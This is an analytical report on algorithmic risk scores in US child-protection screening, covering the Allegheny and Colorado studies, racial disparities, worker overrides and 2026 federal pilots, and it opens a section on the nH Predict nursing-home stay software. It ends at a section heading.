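When a teacher, relative or doctor reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes down the allegations, looks up the household in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Staff call deciding to investigate "screening in" the report.

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation if a report alleges physical, sexual or other abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect, and the score affects the decision only for these discretionary reports. They made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

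Before 2016, screeners could already see earlier reports about a family, arrest records and other county data, but they had hundreds of items to consider and little guidance on how to weigh them. In an April 2024 review of the evidence, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that screeners used to investigate almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismiss one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" presumably means the tool's score, calculated afterwards. If so, the figures measure how often screeners would have disagreed with the tool, not how often they were wrong.

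The tool's designers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014. It had two models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a new report within two years if it didn't. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and screeners saw only the highest score for any child in the report. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two children. If one child scores 1 for a new report and 15 for removal, and the other scores 10 for a new report and 3 for removal, the screener sees 15. Later versions predict only removal, because the county decided that a high score for repeat reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

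In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory" screen-in, although a supervisor could still dismiss it by documenting the reasons. By 2024, if the score was 18 to 20 and the household included a child under 16, the software displayed "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and selected an investigation by default. It defaulted to no investigation if the score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven. Supervisors could override either default. The investigators who visit families never see the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on it.

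Staff have always overridden the tool fairly often. According to the 2019 evaluation summary, they screened in 61% of "mandatory" cases, 47% of other high-scoring cases, 42% of medium-scoring cases and 31% of low-scoring cases. Other studies of the same early period, with different samples, found that staff screened in 66% and 79% of "mandatory" cases.

### Why removal is an imperfect stand-in for harm

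Removal has some advantages as an outcome to predict, because it is serious, the county records it, and a judge has to order it. But it measures what the authorities did, and only indirectly what happened to the child. A child can suffer serious harm without being removed if nobody investigates the family. Another child in equal danger may stay safely at home because the family accepts help.

Past removals may also reflect racial bias. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite research by Baron and colleagues in which reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on such decisions could predict removals accurately and still overstate the danger to Black children. The county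 leaves race out of the version of the model that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, but this would not necessarily prevent the problem, because other data can be related to race.

Some hotline workers also object to the tool predicting removal from home. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed a screener who pointed out that the agency's involvement raises this risk, since only the agency can remove children. Screeners mainly want to know whether a child is safe now, but a 16-year-old from a family with a long history may get a high score when the only new allegation is truancy.

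The designers chose a two-year prediction to complement the workers' focus on immediate danger. That is a reasonable aim, because neglect can harm a child slowly. But workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not know how to combine a long-term risk with their own judgement of whether the child was safe now.

### The fault that produced wrong scores

In the tool's early years, a software fault meant that some database queries returned zero when a family did have records. The tool then calculated the score from incomplete information. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could still see the correct records elsewhere on their computers. It lasted until February 2019, according to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, although Cheng and colleagues say the errors ended in December 2017. (The lead authors of these two papers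 are different people.)

The county later recalculated the scores with the right data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could therefore compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. It analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those over which staff had no discretion. Most scores shown after the launch were correct or nearly so. When they were wrong, they were usually too low.

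Workers clearly took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct removal score was 18 or more.

Yet they did not follow the wrong scores as closely as the right ones:

| Score shown to workers | Correct score | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
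| "Mandatory" screen-in | All such reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory" screen-in | Not in the mandatory range | 57% |

If workers had relied on the score alone, the first two rows would be the same. Reports that should have been "mandatory" were also about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the workers saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings support the workers' decisions. Among the families that staff screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen either score.

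Workers did less well when the score was too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as those with correct ones. Even in the top range, they investigated 57% of the families mistakenly labeled "mandatory". Some of these families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score did not capture, but others may have been investigated because of a software fault.

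### How workers could correct a score they did not know was wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could identify many of the errors. But workers could have produced the same results without noticing that a score was wrong. If they judged each family mainly from the phone call and the records, their decisions would still depart from the displayed score more often when it was wrong. Cheng and colleagues report that screeners normally made a recommendation before they ran the tool, which would have made it easier to judge families this way. The De-Arteaga study had no record of each worker's decision before and after seeing the score, so it cannot provide the two reliance measures used in some of the medical experiments.

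The fault probably caused the largest errors for families with long histories, because it replaced records with zeros, which makes no difference to a family that has no such records. Workers could see those histories, so these mistakes were relatively easy to correct. Workers might do much worse if the records themselves were wrong or the model gave a particular fact too much weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two other things helped: the workers in their study had generally learned to make these decisions without a score, and the tool did not explain its predictions. A list of the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they did not need to check the original records. The second possibility is plausible, given how the dermatologists in Chanda's study responded to citations.

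The Hillman Foundation funded the study, and the researchers collaborated with county staff. Chouldechova and Vaithianathan, one of the tool's designers, had earlier co-written a paper on its development. These ties are relevant to judging the study, but the research also depended on the county's willingness to reveal its own mistake.

### Senior and junior screeners

A screener who has always worked with the tool might find it harder to notice a bad score. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They defined senior screeners as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300.

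Senior screeners were much more likely than junior screeners to recommend an investigation, even when reports had the same displayed score and similar circumstances. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. This could be because they learned the job with the tool or because they had less experience overall, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Junior screeners agreed more closely with the score, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected workers' ability to compensate for the wrong scores the fault produced. The study could have missed a small difference, and it does not show what will happen once every experienced colleague and supervisor has also learned the job with the tool.

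### What workers knew and what they had to guess

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline in 2021, where they interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched 11 of them at work. The visits came after the period that De-Arteaga's team studied, and the county had since updated the model, so the observations cannot directly explain the earlier results. They do show what kinds of information workers use to overrule a score.

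In one case, the tool gave a high score that seemed to depend on the father's records. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode the score. In another, they investigated despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, whom the score did not account for. The model counts earlier reports regardless of why people made them, but workers discounted repeated reports when they believed separated parents were using the hotline against each other.

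Such knowledge can help workers judge a case more accurately than the model does, but it can also mislead them. For example, a parent in a custody dispute may still be telling the truth about neglect. Kawakami's team did not follow up these cases to see whether the workers were right.

Workers knew much less about the model itself. The county had trained staff for three hours before the launch, but few interviewees remembered learning which data the model used or how it weighted them. The county limited this information because it feared that workers would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

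Workers tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored cases. They guessed the score before running the tool, compared unexpected results with colleagues, and sometimes ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Another worker compared using the tool to "religious faith".

Many of the workers' guesses about what affected the score were partly right. For example, they correctly believed that earlier reports and younger children tended to raise it. Some also thought that receiving public assistance raised the score, but the county had removed that information from the model in 2018.

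The workers' belief that larger families got higher scores is harder to judge. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the model gives a negative weight to the number of children. But the screen shows only the highest score in the family, and more children means more chances of a high score. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. If three children's scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one would reach 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real increase would be smaller, but the workers could have been right about the scores they saw even if they were wrong about how the model weighs family size.

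Keeping the model's workings secret did not entirely stop workers from tailoring their entries to influence the score, which was the county's concern. One worker described being careful not to enter too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly. Others said they would pay more attention to the score if they understood it.

### Pressure to agree

Staff who distrusted the tool did not always feel free to overrule it. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff departed from the high-risk default, and some workers believed there was an unofficial limit on overrides. Supervisors also had to write an explanation to dismiss a report covered by that default. The designers intended this requirement to encourage careful thought, but workers called it tedious and said the county rarely acted on their comments.

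Some workers said they had gone along with a score against their own judgement. Kawakami's team also saw a screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a score that was high but below the mandatory range. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the same person had said that the tool had never changed their recommendation.

Hotline staff also faced pressure to dismiss reports. Caseworkers complained when the hotline sent them investigations that seemed unnecessary, and they could not see the score that had prompted the decision. One supervisor dismissed a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid adding to the caseworkers' workload.

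All four supervisors and some screeners found the tool useful when they were unsure, and one screener thought it might counter personal bias, such as bias about a dirty house. Workers found mid-range scores less helpful and generally disregarded them. The interviews included only 13 people, too few to establish how common these views were.

### Two ways to measure the tool's effect on racial disparities

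About half of the discretionary reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13% of residents are Black. Even among reported children, staff have investigated Black children at a higher rate than white children. Whether the tool has widened or narrowed this gap depends on the comparison used.

Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with a hypothetical system that made decisions alone and sent every family with a score of 15 or more for investigation. They also calculated the gap before workers had the tool.

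| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |

These rates are higher than those in the other studies, probably because Cheng and colleagues counted every report that staff had not labelled as screened out. The gaps are therefore more useful than the rates.

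Workers' decisions produced less than half the gap that the tool alone would have. Workers dismissed reports about 22% of Black children whom the tool alone would have screened in, but also investigated about 13% whom it would have screened out. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 as the threshold partly because it produced a realistic number of investigations. The tool alone had one of its largest gaps at that threshold, but workers using the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone at every threshold from 10 upwards.

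Rittenhouse and colleagues asked a more practical question, which was whether introducing the tool had changed the gap between Black and white families. Their method compares the change for one group with the change for the other:

Change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

With the figures in the table, this gives (61.8 − 52.5) − (52.8 − 41.2) = −2.3 percentage points. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, 2010 to 2019, and counted reports instead of children. They estimated that the tool reduced a gap of 10.9 points by 3.3 points, or 31%. After they adjusted for the tool's score and the circumstances of each report, the gap was 6.4 points and the reduction was 48%.

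The findings of both papers can be true, because one compares the workers with an algorithm acting alone and the other compares them with workers who had no algorithm. It may still seem strange that a tool with a gap of 20 points could help to reduce a gap of 11. An invented example shows how. Suppose 70% of reported Black families and 50% of white families have high scores:

| Decision rule | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap in percentage points |
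|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: investigate all high scores and no others | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Workers before: investigate 70% of high-scoring Black families, 60% of high-scoring white families and 20% of all others | 55% | 40% | 15 |
| Workers with the tool: investigate 70% of all high-scoring families and 20% of all others | 55% | 45% | 10 |

In this example, the tool helps by making workers treat high-scoring Black and white families alike, and the workers help by not investigating everyone with a high score. In the real data, the gap also fell most among the highest-scoring reports, by 6.0 points, or 65%. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default to investigate was an important reason.

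The estimate is valid only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time. But when the county introduced the tool, it also gave screeners a larger role in decisions and stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for reports about children aged four to six. Either change could have affected Black and white families differently. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

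Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated that the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. Their comparison group was reports that the law requires staff to investigate. This estimate is less certain than the one for investigations because it met only a lenient test of statistical significance.

Narrowing a gap could harm children if workers did it by ignoring real danger. To check this, the researchers looked at screened-out reports that were followed by a foster care placement within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Investigations that did not lead to foster care within six months also became slightly less common overall, though they rose among the highest-scoring families. These results are encouraging, but they use foster care placement as the measure of harm. If staff screened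 out a report and the child was then hurt at home but never came to the county's attention again, the decision would count as correct.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this and say that nobody commissioned their analysis. Cheng's and Kawakami's teams, which shared many members, relied on the county for access but analysed their data independently.

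### The county's evaluations and its critics

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince at Stanford University to evaluate the first version of the tool. They compared about 31,000 children reported before it was introduced with 34,000 reported afterwards. According to the county's 2019 summary, a larger share of investigated children in the later group had a case opened or were reported again within two months. This suggests that staff became better at choosing whom to investigate, although the improvement faded somewhat, especially for Black children.

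Decisions to dismiss reports did not improve. New reports about dismissed children became slightly more common overall and increased most among those aged four to six, which the county attributes to the change in home visits. The evaluators also found no clear improvement in consistency among 11 screeners, although they could have detected only a large improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners after the county introduced the tool.

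The county's summary lists smaller racial disparities in case openings among its main findings. Overall, the evaluators concluded more cautiously that decisions to investigate had improved moderately, decisions not to investigate had become slightly less accurate, and there were no large or consistent differences between racial groups in these outcomes.

By 2024, the evidence on case openings had become less clear. A later analysis by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that openings had fallen by 20%, but they had fallen by a similar amount among reports that the tool did not affect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services therefore calls the evidence inconclusive in its review. The department is more confident about race, reporting that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk families by 83% and the gap in removals by 73%. These figures come from a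 2023 draft of Rittenhouse's paper, and the 2024 version gives 65% and 48%. The newer estimates are the better guide, although the two removal figures are not directly comparable because the draft's covered only families that staff had investigated.

Critics have objections that these evaluations do not settle. According to the county's review, Stapleton and colleagues held seven discussion groups with a total of 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Participants feared that predictive tools would widen surveillance of families and perpetuate racism, and some thought the money should go to families instead. The county replies that the concerns did not appear justified, that participants had not seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child protection in general.

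The reply is reasonable on whether the tool widened existing racial gaps, but it does not address the objection about surveillance. Families who use public services leave more records for the tool to analyse, and a smaller racial gap does not make this fair to poor families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no relationship between neighbourhood poverty and how often workers investigated the highest-scoring families. That finding concerns the workers' decisions, and poor families could still be more likely to get a high score.

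Other critics say that such tools are too inaccurate. The county answers that the usual alternative, a checklist filled in by a caseworker, is worse. It cites a California comparison in which 74.9% of children rated very high risk by a similar model later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen by a checklist. The model was therefore better at predicting foster care, but the comparison does not address the objection that foster care is a poor measure of maltreatment. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were also among the researchers who made the comparison.

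A randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado measured injuries to children, but neither of the Allegheny evaluations in the county's review did. The county said in April 2024 that it planned to study the tool's effect on child safety. It also planned to train new staff in how the model works, give screeners feedback on their overrides, and perhaps show several scores for different outcomes instead of one. The county was still using the tool then, although Oregon and some other agencies had abandoned similar ones. The review is more than two years old, so it does not show whether Allegheny County still uses the tool in October 2026 or has made the changes it planned.

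## Child-protection teams with and without a risk score: a randomized trial and recorded discussions

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a randomized trial in which child-protection teams could see a risk score for some families but not for others. Unlike the Allegheny evaluators, they used hospital records to find out whether children came to harm.

### How the trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which the researchers do not name. The county is 92% white and somewhat richer than the national average. Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of maltreatment. They read out the caller's account, look up the family's history and agree on whether to send an investigator. They investigate about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally.

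As in Allegheny County, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. The model relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new report. Workers could already look up nearly all of this history. One of them, usually the supervisor, opened the score after the team had heard the report and before it decided. The investigators who visited families did not normally see the score.

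The software assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and kept the same assignment if someone reported the family again. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of cases where they could see one, so they used it at least that often. A coding error disrupted some assignments, but Grimon and Mills excluded or adjusted for most of the affected children, and the two groups looked similar at the start.

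### Investigations and injuries

The score did not change how many families the teams investigated. In one of the researchers' models, the difference was 0.1 percentage points (90% interval −3.4 to 3.6).

Grimon and Mills measured harm by counting hospital visits anywhere in the state. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to treatment for an older injury. They combined six kinds of visit into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergencies, substance exposure, diagnosed maltreatment and intentional injuries. The index is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely children differ. The last three intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

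| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | −0.065 to −0.003 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points | −1.4 to −0.4 |
| Substance-related visits per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | −0.064 to −0.004 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | −0.008 to 0.004 |

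These are 90% intervals, which are narrower than the 95% intervals used in most medical trials. A 95% interval for injuries would run from about 43% fewer to 2% more, so the reduction could be due to chance.

The drop in the worst 1% is the clearest result statistically, but it depends on few children. The percentages imply about 31 children without the score and 16 with it, and some of them may be siblings. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance. They had listed the six kinds of visit but not how to combine them, although other ways of combining them gave similar results.

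All six kinds of visit were less common when teams had the score. A single emergency visit for an injury can count under several headings, so this is weaker support than six separate results would be. Diagnosed maltreatment is the most direct measure, but there was only about one such visit for every 80 children, too few to show much.

Grimon and Mills also looked at children whose scores should have appeared but did not because of a temporary fault. These children did about as well as those whose scores the software hid on purpose, as we would expect if seeing the score mattered. But the interval runs from −0.049 to 0.089, so this check could have missed a benefit almost as large as the main result. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so it is unlikely that families were simply avoiding hospitals.

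### Gaps between groups

Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for other children. All four gaps were smaller with the score, but none of the reductions is statistically clear:

| Group | Gap in harm without the score | Change in gap with the score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.86 to 0.40 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −0.15 | −0.33 to 0.03 |
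| Girls | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.14 to 0.01 |

An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together. Grimon and Mills have since traced it to a problem with a software command.

The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score investigated Black children at a rate 43 percentage points higher than other children. With the score, the gap was about 2 points, a reduction of 40 points (90% interval 11 to 69). But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, and siblings share a single decision. Across all scores, the reduction was 13 points. Both that result and the result of the analysis the researchers had planned in advance could be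 due to chance. The direction matches Allegheny County, where the 2026 version of Rittenhouse's study again found smaller racial gaps in investigations and removals.

### The comparison with the algorithm alone

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. They could not test this directly, because state law requires the county to investigate some reports and forbids it to investigate others, whatever the score. Instead, they used the children whose scores had been hidden to estimate what might have happened if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

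| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's choice | Assumed harm under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | As observed |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | As observed |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit |

The third row favours the algorithm because the researchers assumed that investigated children would have been just as safe without an investigation. For the fourth row, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation, because nobody knows how much one would have helped.

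Teams with the score did better than this simulated algorithm unless the assumed benefit was at least twice the gap in harm between children in foster care and the rest, which would be very large. But the difference was within the margin of error. Since the assumptions favoured the algorithm, even a tie modestly supports leaving the decision to the team, though it does not demonstrate complementarity.

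Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it. The simulation showed no sign that these extra investigations would have made the children safer.

### How a score can help a team that does not follow it

The teams did not use the score to rank families for investigation. The share of families they investigated hardly rose with the score, whether or not they could see it. This was because many high-scoring children already had an open case or a recent investigation, and because the legal grounds for a new investigation depend mostly on the new allegation.

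A score could still improve the choice among families with similar scores. Suppose ten families score 17 and the team has time to investigate three. Without the score, the team spends most of the meeting piecing together the families' histories and picks the three with the most alarming records, but only one of them has a child in danger now. With the score, the team can see immediately that all ten histories are serious, so it asks what has changed, such as a new partner in the home or a parent who has stopped treatment. Two of the three families it picks then have a child in danger. Either way, the team investigates 30% of the families scoring 17, so a comparison of scores and decisions would show no effect.

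Grimon and Mills found some evidence that this happened. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, the later harm index was 0.060 lower when teams had the score (90% interval −0.114 to −0.006), which suggests that they missed fewer children in danger. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated when teams had the score, and 6% when teams did not. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated reports, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

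The evidence on what the teams discussed is weaker. With the score, the share of notes containing words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", rose from 65% to 69%, and the share mentioning siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%. These are small changes in very common words, and some notes were much more detailed than others.

The number itself may not have been necessary, because seeing any score might have reminded teams to think about the family's history. Grimon and Mills say they can't rule this out. A trial could test it by giving some teams a short written summary of the history without a score.

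Teams may also have given more attention to families with scores and less to the others they discussed the same morning. If so, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of the scores, because part of the difference would come from worse decisions about families without them. Discussions took no more time when a score was available, and families without scores did no worse on days when more of the other families had them. These results are reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise.

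The size of the effect is a further reason for caution. Since the number of investigations did not change, most of the benefit must have come from changes in which children were investigated. Suppose that in every 1,000 children, the score led teams to investigate 50 more and to leave out 50 others, who came to no harm. To produce 34 fewer injury visits, the 50 newly investigated children would have to avoid about 0.7 visits each, four times the average number per child in the comparison group. This is possible if they were in exceptional danger, and teams could also use the score whenever someone reported the same child again. But the true reduction is probably smaller than 21%.

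Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped design Allegheny's tool, worked at the research centre that produced the county's tool. She and Emily Putnam-Hornstein led the wider research programme that included the trial, although Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers.

### What workers said when they saw the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The recordings come from a different trial and a different county than those in *Better Together?*, so the two studies do not overlap. Douglas County recorded the meetings soon after introducing its tool, before the pandemic moved them online.

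The researchers had usable recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with a score and others without. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. The county told teams to look at the score only after they had discussed the family and formed a view.

When an extreme score matched that view, workers welcomed it and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful, because they had to either investigate or not. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which could have made a 12 easier to interpret, but workers discussed only the score.

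When the score conflicted with their view, workers usually looked for a reason why the score was wrong. They gave three main explanations:

- The model relied too heavily on old records. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the concerns behind it.
- It gave too much weight to particular risk factors. Workers suspected that a parent's drinking raised the score even if the parent was now sober.
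- It lacked context, such as which parent the child was staying with or whether the family was already getting help.

Some of these criticisms were sound, since the model did leave out the new report, but others were guesses. For example, workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this model did not use them. The training had lasted three hours, and some workers admitted they had not read the materials. The study did not follow the children, so it can't show whether the workers were right to reject a score.

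Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. A score of 16 led a worker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the child.

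Scores and decisions were not clearly related overall (p = 0.72). The estimate is imprecise: with each extra point, the odds of an investigation could have fallen by up to 9% or risen by up to 6%. Workers also knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them keener to justify their own judgement.

### Whether the two studies conflict

In both studies, teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Eiermann and colleagues take the weak link between scores and decisions as confirmation that the score seldom made workers reconsider. But Grimon and Mills found an equally weak link in a trial where the score seems to have benefited children, so a weak link can't show that a score has no effect.

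The two studies differ more on whether the score influenced the discussion. One likely reason is when workers saw it. In Douglas County, they saw it after reaching an initial view, so it could help only if they were willing to change their minds. In the other county, they saw it while still discussing the family, so it could direct their attention without requiring them to reverse a decision. Workers there also seem to have better understood that the score summarised only the family's history.

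This explanation is plausible but untested, because the counties also used different versions of the tool and the recordings captured an early stage of its use. The larger Douglas County trial does little to resolve this. Grimon and Mills report that it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but could not reliably measure later effects on children, partly because of the pandemic. The apparent benefit in *Better Together?* may also be partly due to chance, which would leave less of a difference to explain. A new trial could settle much of this by recording the meetings and randomly varying whether teams see the score before or after their discussion.

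### Scores that direct supervisors' attention

Agencies can also use a score after an investigation has begun, to help supervisors choose which cases to examine more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested this use in a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

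These supervisors therefore responded much more directly to high scores than the Colorado teams did. The drop in reports is encouraging, but it may not reflect safety alone, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the people who prompted the first report. Hospital records would be a useful check.

New York City also uses scores to select cases for review. According to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), the city's model has 279 variables, and neither families nor caseworkers learn that it exists. Project Milk Carton campaigns against such tools, so its account needs checking against official records. If the account is right, New York caseworkers, unlike the Allegheny screeners, can't point out that a score rests on a mistake.

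### Tools that agencies dropped or expanded

Illinois stopped using Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that estimated a child's chance of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton reports that the tool gave more than 4,100 children a probability of at least 90% and 369 children under nine a score of 100%, but missed some children who later died. If the probabilities of at least 90% had been accurate, about 3,700 of those children would have died or suffered serious injury without help. Scores like these would give workers good reason to ignore the tool. Project Milk Carton also reports that a 2022 evaluation of the same product in another setting found no evidence that it reduced severe maltreatment.

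Oregon dropped its screening tool in 2022. Grimon and Mills cite the state as an example of those holding back from such tools because of concerns about bias, and Project Milk Carton says the decision came weeks after an Associated Press investigation into the tool's racial patterns. Los Angeles has expanded its use of a risk score. Project Milk Carton counts 3,829 false alarms in a pilot there, but this number is hard to judge without knowing how many alerts were correct.

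Results from individual agencies may be a poor guide to the average effect. Eiermann (2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that using such tools during investigations reduced the number of confirmed maltreatment cases by about 1%. The reduction was mainly among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. The count alone doesn't show whether workers avoided unjustified findings or missed real maltreatment.

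### The federal pilots of 2026

On 28 May 2026, the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) announced $6 million for child-welfare agencies to try predictive analytics. ACF (2026) linked the funding to an executive order by President Trump. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports that the agency hopes to identify both high-risk families and low-risk families who do not need to be in the system, and that critics worry about surveillance and bias.

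StateScoop lists the ten recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot that was due to begin on 30 September. Indiana plans to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families, rather than one that scores reports of maltreatment, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

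In Tulsa Today's *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026), Oklahoma's child-welfare director promises that data will never replace workers' experience and judgement. Colorado's teams also kept full control of their decisions, but the effect of a score may still depend on when workers see it and how well they understand it. Agencies will have to decide when to show the score and how well workers need to understand it before they can know whether the tool helps.

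The grants are large enough to pay for a tool like the one in *Better Together?*, which cost about $280,000 over its first two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that. If several agencies showed a score for a random half of families and counted injuries the same way, their combined results could show much more reliably whether the 21% reduction in Colorado was real.

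## Care for older and disabled adults: predicted stays, allotted hours and AI-written assessments

Even when a person signs every decision, staff who arrange care for older and disabled adults may have much less freedom in practice than Colorado's child-protection teams, who could see a risk score and still decide which families to investigate. Managers can penalise staff for departing from a prediction, as former employees say happened at the US company naviHealth. A government can write a rule that sets hours of care directly from an assessment, as Arkansas did in 2016. When software drafts the assessment, as it now does in many British councils, a social worker may sign it without noticing what it leaves out.

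### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Older Americans can get their federal health insurance, Medicare, directly from the government or through a private Medicare Advantage plan. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Private plans must provide the same basic coverage, but the government pays them a fixed amount per member, so they save money when a patient leaves sooner.

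naviHealth manages care after hospital for several of these insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of them, bought the company in 2020. Its nH Predict software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need to stay and sets a target discharge date. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated the company for the health news outlet STAT, report that staff run it while the patient is in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing home.

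The estimate is based on how long earlier patients stayed, which doesn't always reflect how much care they needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or their insurance is poor. If many earlier patients left too soon, the software would predict similarly short stays for new patients. Patients also vary widely around the average, and one who is sicker than average may well need a longer stay. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no studies of how accurate the estimates were.

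Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate when concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, but might have reached the same conclusion without it. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

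### A target of 1%

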